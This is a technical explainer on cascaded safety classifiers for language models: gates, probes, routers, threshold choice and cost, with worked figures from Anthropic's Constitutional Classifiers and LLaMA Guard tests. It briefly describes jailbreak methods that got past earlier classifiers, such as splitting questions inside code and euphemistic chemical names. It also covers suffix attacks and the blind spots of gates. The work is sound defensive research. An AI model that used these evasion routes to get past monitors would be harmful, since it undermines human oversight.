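When the first stage had a low threshold, the pair often did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors. The probe may give a low score to a harmless prompt that the large classifier would wrongly flag, and so screen it out, while most real attacks score high on both. As the threshold rises, the first stage starts to skip real attacks. At high thresholds the pair could do worse than the first stage alone, because the system treats every skipped attack as harmless, however close its score was to the threshold.

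Their measure of performance was recall averaged over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Under this measure, the pair can gain recall as well as precision, because the large classifier's threshold can be adjusted. Suppose a guard catches 85% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, or 90% at a rate of 2%, and a gate removes half of the false alarms and 3% of the correct detections. Behind this gate, the guard at its more sensitive setting has a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 87.3%, compared with 85% for the guard alone at the same false-positive rate.

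This only works with a guard that has an adjustable threshold. LLaMA Guard returned a fixed verdict in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's setup. A guard that reasons before answering may produce scores, but almost none between the extremes. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of such a guard's scores were at zero or one, and holding its false-positive rate to 1% left it with about a tenth of its recall.

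With a fixed guard, simple algebra shows when the gate raises F1. The gate has to remove more than

2/F1 − 1

false alarms for each correct detection it loses, where F1 is the guard's own score. For a guard with an F1 of 0.8, that is 1.5 false alarms. The invented guard in the earlier table of 10,000 prompts had an F1 of 0.623, so it needed 2.2. Its gate removed nine false alarms and lost four detections, a ratio of 2.25, which is why the two F1 scores came out level.

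In a safety-review test from *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026), the gain appeared and then shrank. JEV, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with a probability, first screened 540 requests, 225 of them unsafe. A language model then reviewed the requests that JEV forwarded.

| JEV threshold | Share of requests reviewed | Unsafe requests missed | Safe requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
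| No first stage | 100% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 0.1 | 65.6% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 0.2 | 58.9% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 53.3% | 15.1% | 3.5% |

Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 removed about six false alarms and added one miss. Moving it from 0.2 to 0.3 removed about five more but added seven misses. Li compared the thresholds on the same requests that produced these numbers, so results on new requests may be slightly worse. Anthropic's result may also overstate a gate's benefit, because its harmless test prompts included many that looked dangerous. Ordinary traffic has fewer of these, so a gate has fewer false alarms to remove.

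### Escalating only the uncertain cases

The basic rule sends the guard the prompts that the gate scores as most likely to be harmful, including those it scores as almost certainly harmful. Another rule uses the gate's own decision whenever it is confident in either direction. For example, the gate could clear prompts with a probability of harm below 5%, flag those above 95%, and send the rest to a larger guard.

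The first detector's probabilities then have to be calibrated. If it gives a group of prompts a 95% probability of being harmful, about 95% of them should be harmful. Expected calibration error measures how far a detector is from this by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tested 18 guards from four families on ten benchmarks and found calibration errors from 6% to 28%. After a correction fitted on labeled examples, most fell below 2.5%. A cascade from a guard with 2 billion parameters to one with 8 billion then came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy, at 55% lower cost.

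That is a good result on benchmarks, but accuracy barely reflects how well a system catches rare attacks. If 1% of prompts are attacks, missing all of them lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, so an operator would also need to see recall. The first stage is also a full guard, which needs far more compute than a probe. If compute is proportional to model size, running the small guard on every prompt uses 25% of the compute needed to run the large guard on every prompt. The remaining 20% covers deferring about one prompt in five to the large guard.

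One way to correct the detector's raw scores is temperature scaling, which divides them by a single number. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with a slope and an offset, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. The step function can be very accurate, but it gives every score on a step the same value, which leaves fewer places to set a threshold. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested eleven small language models that stated their own confidence and found that isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct levels to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept them all.

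Calibration matters much less for the basic rule, because Platt scaling never changes the order of the scores. A threshold chosen from data therefore skips the same prompts with or without scaling. Calibration helps when the operator wants to set the threshold as a probability or needs to know where the detector is least certain.

Sending the least certain prompts to the larger model also assumes that the larger model does well on them. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) proves that a threshold on calibrated error probability gives the lowest cost for a target accuracy, provided that the large model is as accurate on escalated inputs as on all inputs. This nearly held in the paper's test, where F1 was 0.928 on escalated inputs and 0.932 overall. But the task was extracting details such as camera and lens names from photo searches. A cleverly disguised attack could easily be hard for both the detector and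 the guard, and sending it to the guard would then waste a call.

### A router trained on the small guard's mistakes

*SafeRoute* aims to predict when a larger guard would help. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) paired Llama-Guard-3-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, with its 8-billion-parameter version. They ran both on labeled training examples and assigned each example a 1 only if the small guard was wrong and the large one was right. Examples that both guards got wrong received a 0, since using the large guard wouldn't have corrected the error.

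The router is a small three-layer neural network trained on these labels. Its input is the activations that the small guard computes at the last token before it outputs its classification, so the router adds little computation. If the router's score is above 0.5, the large guard's classification is used. Otherwise, the small guard's classification is kept. Because few examples had the label 1, the team used a language model to write seven paraphrases of each training example.

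| System | Inputs sent to the large guard | Average F1 on six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | 0% | 0.672 |
| Large guard alone | 100% | 0.750 |
| SafeRoute | 19.7% | 0.755 |

SafeRoute could match the large guard with a fifth of the calls because the small guard is sometimes right when the large one is wrong. On WildGuardMix, a test set of prompts paired with answers, the small guard caught 66.3% of the harmful cases and the large one 62.1%. A basic gate in front of the large guard could not have caught more than 62.1%, but SafeRoute caught 64.5%, with higher precision than either guard alone. A perfect router would have sent only 5.3% of the set to the large guard and reached an F1 of 0.815, compared with SafeRoute's 0.731.

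Lee and colleagues also compared the SafeRoute router with deferring to the large guard when the small guard was uncertain. On ToxicChat, SafeRoute took 75 seconds and had an F1 of 0.504, while deferring uncertain cases took 94 seconds and had an F1 of 0.457. Temperature scaling made the small guard defer more often, which raised F1 to 0.483 but took 123 seconds. The small guard's uncertainty shows that a prompt is hard, but not whether the large guard would classify it correctly.

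The advantage was less consistent with another large guard, IBM's Granite Guardian. On three of the six test sets, some of the uncertainty rules gave a slightly higher F1 but took longer.

SafeRoute also differs from an entropy gate in which attacks it escalates. It sent persuasive rewrites of harmful requests to the large guard most often, and GCG suffixes much less often, perhaps because the small guard had already learned to recognize GCG. An entropy gate responds to suffixes but may miss persuasive prose. SafeRoute is therefore a better fit for a guard that covers harmful content in general, if the operator can run a 1-billion-parameter model on every prompt.

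### Choosing among several detectors

SCOUT, a system by Zhang and colleagues, chooses detectors separately for each input. It targets prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, such as a web page or email. For each new input, SCOUT finds the ten most similar examples in a bank of 400 with recorded results. A 4-billion-parameter language model then uses these records to predict which of seven lightweight detectors will be right.

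A predictor selects the cheap detectors that are likely to be right about an input. These run in parallel and vote, with more weight for those that did well on similar examples. If the weighted agreement reaches a threshold, the vote decides. If not, the input goes to GPT-4o, unless the predictor's output is that GPT-4o will be wrong too. If the predictor selects no detectors, GPT-4o decides without a vote.

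On the 450-input benchmark, with the agreement threshold at 0.875, SCOUT missed 6.3% of attacks, compared with 11.8% when GPT-4o judged every input. It took 395 seconds instead of 656, but let through 92.8% of benign inputs instead of 97.9%. That is 14 fewer missed attacks and about ten more false alarms, a good trade on a benchmark where more than half the inputs are attacks. In traffic with one attack per thousand inputs, the same rates would mean about 900 extra false alarms for each additional attack caught.

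Some of the gain comes from having several detectors. When all seven voted, without the predictor selecting among them, and GPT-4o handled the split votes, the system missed 9.0% of attacks, already fewer than GPT-4o missed alone.

Zhang and colleagues chose their settings on the same benchmark, so their test on three other benchmarks with those settings unchanged is more convincing. They tried two judges on each, and SCOUT missed fewer attacks than the judge alone in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, misses rose from 0.8% to 13.8%. Most of the detectors were close to chance in that combination, and no method of choosing among them could make up for that.

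The predictor is also half the size of many guards. Running it before a 1.5-second call to GPT-4o makes sense, but running it before an 8-billion-parameter guard that answers in one word would cancel most of the saving.

### Averaging the two scores

The basic rule discards the gate's score once the guard has been called. Anthropic's newer system keeps it. For each exchange that the probe escalates, Cunningham and colleagues combine the raw scores of the probe and the larger classifier:

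final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A raw score of zero corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and a positive score means harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a 3 and the classifier gives it a −1. The classifier alone would clear it, but the final score is 1.2, so a system with its threshold at zero would flag it. If the probe gives a 1 and the classifier a −3, the final score is −0.8, and the system clears the exchange.

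Averaging helps most when the two detectors make different mistakes. The probe and a separate classifier ranked recorded attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Averaging the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than using either alone or averaging two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues picked the weights that did best on the test data, which somewhat inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

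Testers who tried to break the full system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. An earlier two-stage system, in which the larger classifier decided alone, had five in 569,000. The newer system had a lower rate, but the comparison is based on only six vulnerabilities, and the systems also had different first stages and protected different models.

### Which errors each rule can repair

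The rules differ in which mistakes the rest of the system can correct.

| Rule | Attack the guard would miss | False alarm the guard would raise | Attack the first detector confidently clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip low scores; guard decides the rest | Never caught | Removed if the gate skips it | Lost |
| Defer uncertain cases | Caught if the first detector is confident it is harmful | Removed if the first detector is confident it is benign | Lost |
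| SafeRoute | Caught if the small guard flags it and the router keeps that verdict | Removed if the small guard clears it and the router keeps that verdict | Caught if the router calls the large guard, which flags it |
| SCOUT | Caught if the cheap detectors agree it is an attack | Removed if they agree it is benign | Caught if other detectors outvote the mistake, or if the judge flags it |
| Average the scores | Caught if the gate escalates it with a high enough score | Removed if the gate's score is low enough | Lost |

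A rule that can catch attacks the guard misses can also flag harmless prompts that the guard would clear. Under the basic rule, a false alarm from the gate adds one guard call, but under the other rules it may lead the system to refuse a harmless request. The basic rule is therefore a sensible default for a crude gate such as perplexity, and the others need a gate that the operator would trust to block some prompts by itself.

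Under three of the rules, an attack that the first detector confidently clears never reaches the guard. Such errors are most likely with unfamiliar attacks, and calibrating the detector on familiar attacks doesn't prevent them.

### Why the best stand-alone threshold is usually wrong for a gate

Developers often publish a detector with the threshold that gave it the best F1. F1 gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed attack, which can be reasonable when the detector makes the final decision. In a gate, a false alarm usually just adds a guard call, so the threshold should normally be lower.

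A rough calculation puts the gate's threshold about 40 times lower than a stand-alone detector's. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a guard call, 100 to wrongly refusing a harmless prompt, and 10,000 to missing an attack. A stand-alone detector should flag a prompt when letting it through has a higher expected loss than refusing it, which happens above a probability of harm of about 1%. Now suppose the detector instead sends prompts to a guard with a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Escalating a benign prompt adds a loss of 1 for the call, plus an average of 1 for the chance that the guard wrongly refuses it. Escalating an attack reduces the loss by an average of 8,500. The gate should therefore escalate a prompt when its probability of harm is above about 0.02%.

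Anthropic's thresholds reflect this difference. In its first two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the larger classifier to a threshold at which it would flag 0.1% of ordinary chats if used alone. They set the first stage to escalate the vast majority of known attacks, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier.

The published threshold can also be too low to save many guard calls. For example, global perplexity's F1 on the balanced test was no better than the F1 from flagging every prompt.

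In one of SafeRoute's tests, improving the router made the whole system less accurate as measured by F1. Using activations from the small guard's fourteenth layer instead of its last raised the router's F1 at predicting useful escalations from 0.505 to 0.566. But with the threshold still at 0.5, the router escalated only 10.8% of inputs instead of 19.7%, and the system's F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.738. A lower threshold might have reversed that result. An operator should therefore choose the threshold by its effect on the final verdicts.

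Maximizing the hybrid's F1 isn't a good way to choose the threshold, because F1 may barely change over a wide range of thresholds. In the LLaMA Guard test by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, the calls saved varied from 22.3% to 42.2% while the hybrid F1 stayed the same to two decimal places. It is better to set the largest drop in recall that the service can accept, and then save as many calls as possible within that limit.

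### Choosing the threshold on one sample and testing it on another

For the basic rule, this takes five steps:

1. Collect labeled attacks and a sample of ordinary traffic, and run both the gate and the guard on all of them. Keep the attacks that the guard catches, since the gate makes no difference to the others.
2. Decide what share of these caught attacks the hybrid may lose. A limit of 5% means a retained recall of at least 95%.
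3. Split the caught attacks at random into a selection sample and a test sample. Keep paraphrases and other near-copies together, so that no attack appears in both.
4. On the selection sample, find the highest threshold that stays within the limit. With 200 caught attacks and a limit of 5%, the gate may skip ten, so the threshold is the eleventh-lowest score.
5. Measure the retained recall on the test sample and the calls saved on the ordinary traffic. If the result leads to a new threshold, test that one on fresh data.

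An operator who also calibrates the scores needs a separate sample for calibration. Kotte used 22,500 queries to calibrate, 15,000 to choose the threshold and 37,500 to test the result.

The test sample matters because the threshold is chosen so that the selection sample always meets the limit. Li measured how well such thresholds hold up on new data, using several kinds of yes/no decision that software agents make. For each, Li chose a threshold that missed 5% of the positives in a random half of the data, measured the miss rate on the other half, and repeated this for 500 random splits. The median miss rate stayed near 5%, so about half of the splits exceeded the target. For tasks with 100 to 200 positives, the 95th percentile was 10% to 17%, so one split in twenty missed at least two to three times as many positives as intended. With 800 positives, the 95th percentile was 6% to 8%.

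Small samples do badly because the threshold depends on only a few examples. If half of 100 positives are used to choose the threshold, 5% of those 50 is only two or three examples, and one unusually high or low score among them can move the threshold a long way. The same problem affected the safety review with JEV. At a threshold of 0.1, the first stage seemed to add no misses, but when Li chose thresholds on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the first stage added at least one miss in 47% of the splits.

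An operator can allow for this by skipping fewer attacks in the selection sample than the limit permits. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, choose when one model should defer to another with a formula from a method called conformal risk control. For missed attacks, it becomes

(skipped attacks + 1) / (caught attacks in the sample + 1) ≤ tolerated loss

This keeps the average loss within the limit over many repetitions of the whole procedure, but the loss at any one threshold can still exceed it. For a stronger guarantee, the operator can use the binomial distribution to find the maximum number of attacks the gate can skip in the sample while still giving 95% confidence that its true loss is at most 5%.

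| Caught attacks in the selection sample | 5% of them | Most the gate may skip for an average loss of at most 5% | Most it may skip for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 200 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 800 | 40 | 39 | 29 |

With 100 attacks, the operator has to set a very low threshold to keep the stronger promise, which adds many guard calls. The operator can come much closer to the limit with 800, so collecting more attacks can reduce guard calls even if the gate doesn't improve.

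Both calculations assume that future attacks resemble those in the sample, and the estimate of guard calls assumes the same of ordinary traffic. *UniGuard* (2026) tuned a small guard to decide at least 80% of cases itself and defer the rest to a person or a stronger model. On three other benchmarks, it decided about three-quarters. A version trained without a penalty for poor calibration decided only about two-fifths, so it would have deferred about three times as many cases as planned.

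## Working out what the gate really saves

The threshold determines how many prompts skip the guard, but the operator still has to run the gate on every prompt. The skipped guard calls may also need less compute than average, and some of them may not have delayed users anyway.

### Calls saved

Calls saved, s, depends on the prevalence π, the share t of attacks on which the gate fires, and the share f of benign prompts on which it fires. Escalated attacks make up πt of all prompts, and escalated benign prompts make up (1 − π)f. The gate skips the rest:

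s = 1 − [πt + (1 − π)f]

Rearranging gives s = (1 − f) − π(t − f). When attacks are rare, the last term is close to zero, so s is close to 1 − f. A perfect gate fires on every attack and on nothing else, so t is 1, f is 0 and s is 1 − π.

For example, suppose a gate fires on 95% of attacks and 10% of benign prompts:

| Prevalence | Calls saved | Calls a perfect gate would save |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 50% |
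| 10% | 81.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 89.2% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 89.9% | 99.9% |

On a test set that is half attacks, a gate can save more than 50% of calls only by skipping attacks. A calls-saved figure from such a test is therefore a poor guide to savings on a live service. An operator can take t from the test, measure f on ordinary traffic, and recalculate s with a realistic attack prevalence.

Li found the same limit with a gate that decides whether a retrieved passage is relevant enough to send to a language model. Even a perfect gate could have saved only 58% of the calls, because the other passages were relevant. With thresholds that lost 5% of the answerable queries, JEV saved 20% of the calls, and LAYA, an open model that runs on the operator's own hardware, saved less than 8%.

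### Cost per prompt and the break-even point

The operator pays for the gate on every prompt and for the guard only on escalated ones:

cost per prompt = gate cost + (1 − s) × guard cost

A guard-only system makes one guard call per prompt. If a gate removes a share s of those calls, it saves money only if running it on a prompt costs less than s times a guard call. As a share of the guard-only cost, the net saving is s − r, where r is the gate's cost per prompt divided by the cost of a guard call.

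Suppose the gate saves 90% of guard calls. With a linear probe, the net saving in compute is almost the full 90%. It falls to 85% with a text classifier that uses a twentieth of the compute of a guard call, and to 57% with a gate that uses a third. If that last gate saved only 30% of calls, the hybrid would use 3% more compute than the guard alone.

In their 2025 experiment with cheap first stages, Cunningham and colleagues used the same cost formula but measured the escalation rate only on harmless inputs. They assumed that harmful inputs make up a negligible share of production traffic, in which case s is close to 1 − f.

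The two stages cost the same when the escalation rate equals r, the cost of a gate call divided by the cost of a call to the slower stage. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) worked this out for web requests in *Escalate or Close*, with JEV as the gate and a slower examination behind it. If 5% of benign requests are escalated, the slow stage costs more in total than JEV once one examination costs more than 20 JEV calls. If an examination costs less than that, most of the money goes to the gate, so a cheaper gate is a better investment than a more selective one.

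These formulas leave out the work of labeling data and maintaining a second detector, and the harm from attacks that the gate misses.

### Why money saved differs from calls saved

The percentage of calls saved counts every prompt equally, but a guard uses more compute on longer prompts. Suppose nine prompts have 100 tokens each and one has 5,000. A gate that skips the nine short prompts saves 90% of the calls but only about 15% of the tokens. A gate is especially likely to skip short prompts and send long ones to the guard if its scores rise with length, as a running sum of entropy can.

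*CascadeFilter* (2026) sets thresholds for sorting documents in three stages. It accounts for differences in document length by adding up each document's own cost at every stage it reaches. The total is still a modeled cost and may differ from the invoice.

In Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a probe flags or clears the prompts it is confident about and defers the rest to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. It deferred about 8% of the time, and the pair made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though with wide error bars. If all prompts cost the same, deferring 8% of them would bring the cost down only to about a twelfth. Length may also explain this difference, since the deferred prompts may have been much shorter than average. One set of test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while another stayed below 10,000. This is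 an inference, and the two figures could also come from different threshold settings.

Batching lowers the cost of each guard call, roughly sixfold in the test of Qwen3Guard-8B with eight inputs at once, so a gate must cost less to run if it is to save money. A gate also makes batches harder to fill. If it sends only one prompt in ten to the guard, a batch of eight takes ten times as long to fill, and the operator has to either delay those prompts or run smaller, less efficient batches.

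Whether skipped calls reduce the bill depends on how the operator pays. A company that buys guard calls by the token saves money immediately. One that rents processors by the hour saves only when it can return some of them or give them other work. If peak traffic needs ten processors for the guard, a gate that skips 90% of prompts might let the operator return nine. If one processor already handles the peak, the gate only leaves it idle for longer. The gate itself adds very little to the bill if it runs on idle hardware.

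The percentage of calls saved is closest to the percentage of money saved when the gate costs almost nothing and the skipped cases would have cost about as much as the others. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a system that stops people from reaching other users' data on a website. A database lookup settles most requests, and a language model handles the rest. In a test with 55 requests, the system made 3.9 model calls per run, compared with 32.7 for a system that relied on a single model agent. It cost $0.003 instead of $0.029, so calls and cost were both about 90% lower.

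### Waiting time

The median delay in the same test fell from 1.39 seconds to about a millisecond. That is an improvement for most requests, but the median doesn't reflect the slowest ones. Any request the lookup couldn't settle still had to wait for the model.

If the two stages run one after the other, the average wait follows the cost formula, with times in place of costs. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) measured such delays with a 4-billion-parameter security model that first gives a quick answer without generating text, and generates text only when that answer is uncertain. The table shows average times in milliseconds. The last column is an inference from the formula, assuming escalated cases take an average amount of time.

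| Task | Quick answer alone | Generated answer alone | Both stages | Implied share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting phishing emails | 61 | 635 | 65 | 0.6% |
| Judging whether an AI agent acted dangerously | 81 | 568 | 133 | 9% |
| Finding vulnerable Java code | 111 | 616 | 335 | 36% |
| Answering questions about malware reports | 456 | 750 | 1,372 | More than 100% |

The cascade in the last row was slower than its second stage alone. Escalating every case would account for only 1,206 milliseconds, so the escalated cases probably took longer than average, or switching between the stages added time. A quick answer that takes 61% as long as a generated one saves time only if it settles more than 61% of cases.

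A gate may save no waiting time when the guard runs in parallel with the main model. Cunningham and colleagues note that a separate classifier much smaller than the main model can run this way without delaying the first word of the answer. Skipping the guard then saves only compute. A probe gate could add delay, because the guard can't start until the probe has produced its score. Cunningham and colleagues accept that two-stage systems are slower on the small fraction of inputs that reach the second stage.

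Another option is to let the answer go ahead and review it afterward. OpenAI sometimes runs its safety reasoning this way, so users don't wait but the system can still intervene. Systems that check the answer as the model writes it must choose how much text to check at once. *Exstill* (2026) notes that with bigger pieces, users either wait longer or see more unchecked text.

### How a 23.9% saving became 4.3%

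Li audited the costs of the safety review in which JEV screened requests and sent some on to a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for review. At a threshold of 0.1, JEV sent on 65.6% of the requests, which avoided 34.4% of the reviews. The first version of the study reported a cost saving of 23.9%, but it left out JEV's own tokens. Counting them reduced the saving to 4.3%.

The first drop, from 34.4% of requests to 23.9% of the reviewer's cost, occurs because the average skipped request cost about 0.7 times as much to review as the average request overall. Li doesn't explain why, but plainly harmless requests were probably shorter or led to shorter reviews, and the reviewer's price depends on both input and output tokens.

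The second drop, of 19.6 percentage points, is the cost of running JEV on every request. This agrees with Li's statement that one JEV call costs about 20% of a review. Reviewing a million requests cost $72. The gate avoided about $17 of that but cost about $14 to run, so it saved roughly $3.

| JEV threshold | Reviews avoided | Saving without JEV's cost | Saving with JEV's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
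| 0.05 | 24.8% | 14.9% | −4.7% |
| 0.1 | 34.4% | 23.9% | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | 41.1% | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| 0.3 | 46.7% | 38.7% | 19.1% |

Of the values in the third column, Li reports only the 23.9%. The others are inferred by adding back the same 19.6 points. At a threshold of 0.05, the gate avoided a quarter of the reviews but still made the system more expensive. The thresholds that saved more money also missed more unsafe requests.

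The simple formula, s − r, gives a saving of 14.8% at a threshold of 0.1. This is too high because the formula counts every skipped review at the average cost, and the skipped reviews cost less than that. An operator can correct this by replacing s with the skipped prompts' share of the guard-only bill.

The saving was small mainly because the reviewer was cheap. It handled six requests per call, which spread the cost of its instructions across them. If each review had cost ten times as much, JEV would have added about 2% instead of 20%, and the saving would have been about 22%.

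The saving was also smaller because about 42% of the requests were unsafe. The reported counts imply that, at the 0.1 threshold, JEV sent on between 41% and 49% of the safe requests for review. At those rates, it would avoid 50% to 58% of reviews if 1% of requests were unsafe. The saving might be larger still on ordinary traffic, because Li's set included safe requests that resembled unsafe ones.

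The gate did more to reduce waiting time. At thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, it released 34% to 41% of requests in about 0.3 seconds. The remaining requests waited for both models. A batch of reviews took a median of 4.1 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 33 seconds.

Li also tried LAYA as the gate for the same reviewer, but it had to forward 99.3% of requests to preserve recall. In another test, LAYA answered when its confidence was high and sent the other decisions to JEV. This kept 41.7% of decisions local and cut spending on JEV by 45%, so the skipped calls cost slightly more than average. It saved $16 per million decisions, but accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.7%.

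### Anthropic's four systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, gives the most detailed production figures. It compares four systems for stopping Claude from helping with weapons. The previous-generation system used one classifier for prompts and a smaller one for answers. Attackers got past it by hiding pieces of a question in a long computer program, or by having Claude refer to chemicals as "food flavorings".

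Anthropic replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the main model is writing. It caught more of these attacks but needed 50% more compute. The next two systems put a gate in front of a newer exchange classifier. The two-stage cascade used a smaller language model as the gate, and the production-grade system used a linear probe.

| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
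|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.00878 |
| Production-grade, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.00505 |

In the two-stage cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With the cost of one second-stage call set to 1, the cost per exchange is:

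- first stage: 0.333
- second stage: 0.10 × 1 = 0.100
- total: 0.433

The first stage therefore accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the compute, as Anthropic reports. The gate saved 90% of second-stage calls but only 57% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. Halving the escalation rate would have reduced total compute by 12%, while a first stage that used no compute would have reduced it by 77%.

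A probe used as the first stage adds almost no compute. In the production-grade system it escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the average exchange should take about as much compute as 0.055 second-stage calls. That is 7.9 times less than 0.433, close to the roughly eightfold reduction Anthropic reports. Compared with the single exchange classifier, compute fell about 40-fold, from 150 to 3.5 in the table's units.

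Not all of that reduction came from the gate. Anthropic attributes a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone, including improvements to the software that runs it. This allows a rough breakdown, in which the value of 50 is inferred from the threefold reduction:

| Change | Compute before | Compute after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer second-stage model and software | 150 | 50 | 3 times |
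| Adding a first stage at a third of the cost | 50 | 27.8 | 1.8 times |
| Replacing that first stage with a probe | 27.8 | 3.5 | 7.9 times |

By this breakdown, gating with the probe cut compute about 14-fold. Based on the escalation rate alone, sending on 5.5% of traffic should cut it about 18-fold. The published figures are approximate, so the gate probably contributed a factor of 14 to 18, and newer models and software a factor of 2.4 to 3.

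All these figures compare the safeguards with one another. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also gives the compute they add to running Claude itself, which is about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first published version. The two sets of figures are consistent, because 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%, close to the reported 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues report an even larger saving on recorded attempts to get weapons information. A probe and a small classifier together stopped more attacks than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. A reduction that large requires an escalation rate of about 1%, well below the 5.5% in production.

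### Refusals and attacks in the same comparison

The probe system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% published for the original classifiers. The rate is only about a third lower than that of the last-generation system in the table, and it is higher than the two-stage cascade's 0.036%. The systems ran on different Claude models at different times, so changes in traffic could account for some of these differences.

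To measure robustness, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get around the safeguards. Participants looked for one method of getting detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The count of attempts included only participants with more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for something else.

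The adversarial testing gives no sign that the gates made the system easier to break, but it can't show that the final system is stronger than the others. If the final system had been as weak as the previous generation, testers would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. Assuming discoveries were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

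Anthropic also changed the test for the two later, gated systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with grading guides, and changed the rewards. Better-informed testers should find more vulnerabilities, so these systems may be stronger than their rates suggest.

Nobody in the reward program found a method that worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail against either gated system. Experts outside the program found universal methods against the two-stage cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe system and found only one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work.

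### Figures from other laboratories

Later documents from the large laboratories give fewer numbers. *Exstill* reviewed how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI screen traffic in November 2026, but still used DeepMind's January figures for the cost of DeepMind's cascade. DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini, but its 8% deferral rate comes from test data and may not match live traffic.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, including classifiers that read the model's activations, but doesn't give their costs or escalation rates. OpenAI also monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use outside the company for unauthorized actions by the model, and says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost".

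## Computing the combined F1: the LLaMA Guard test worked through

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested their entropy gate, CPD, in front of two versions of Meta's LLaMA Guard. They published enough figures to rebuild most of the outcome counts, which show how many attacks and false alarms went into a result such as "42.2% of calls saved at an F1 of 0.82".

The test stream has 17,297 prompts and is separate from the paper's balanced test set. It contains 724 malicious requests with an optimized suffix (a prevalence of 4.2%) and 16,573 benign questions and instructions. The attacks probably come from GCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, because a smaller experiment in the same paper used exactly 724 attacks from those three programs. Some of the GCG suffixes also target LLaMA Guard, which lowers its recall.

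Both guards are old models, LLaMA Guard 1 from 2023 with 7 billion parameters and LLaMA Guard 2 from 2024 with 8 billion. On an H100, a data-center graphics processor, LLaMA Guard 2 took 0.51 seconds per prompt and LLaMA Guard 1 took 0.55, so LLaMA Guard 1 needs about 2.6 hours for the whole stream.

### The published results

Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared CPD, windowed perplexity and global perplexity as gates. For windowed perplexity, they report a best block length of 5 tokens for LLaMA Guard 1 and 10 for LLaMA Guard 2.

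| Guard | Gate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 | None | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0 |
| LLaMA Guard 1 | CPD | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 7,301 (42.2%) |
| LLaMA Guard 1 | Windowed perplexity | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 3,140 (18.2%) |
| LLaMA Guard 1 | Global perplexity | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 8 (0.0%) |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | None | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0 |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | CPD | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 5,852 (33.8%) |
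| LLaMA Guard 2 | Windowed perplexity | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 2,331 (13.5%) |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | Global perplexity | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 27 (0.2%) |

If the skipped prompts were of average length, CPD saved about 67 minutes of LLaMA Guard 1's 2.6 hours.

### From rounded scores back to counts

Multiplying recall by the number of attacks gives the number of attacks caught. For LLaMA Guard 1 alone, that is 0.85 × 724, or about 615. Dividing 615 by the precision, 0.77, gives about 799 flagged prompts, of which about 184 were false alarms. The same steps for the hybrid with CPD give about 594 attacks caught and 139 false alarms.

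| Final result | LLaMA Guard 1 alone | With the CPD gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, flagged (TP) | 615 | 594 |
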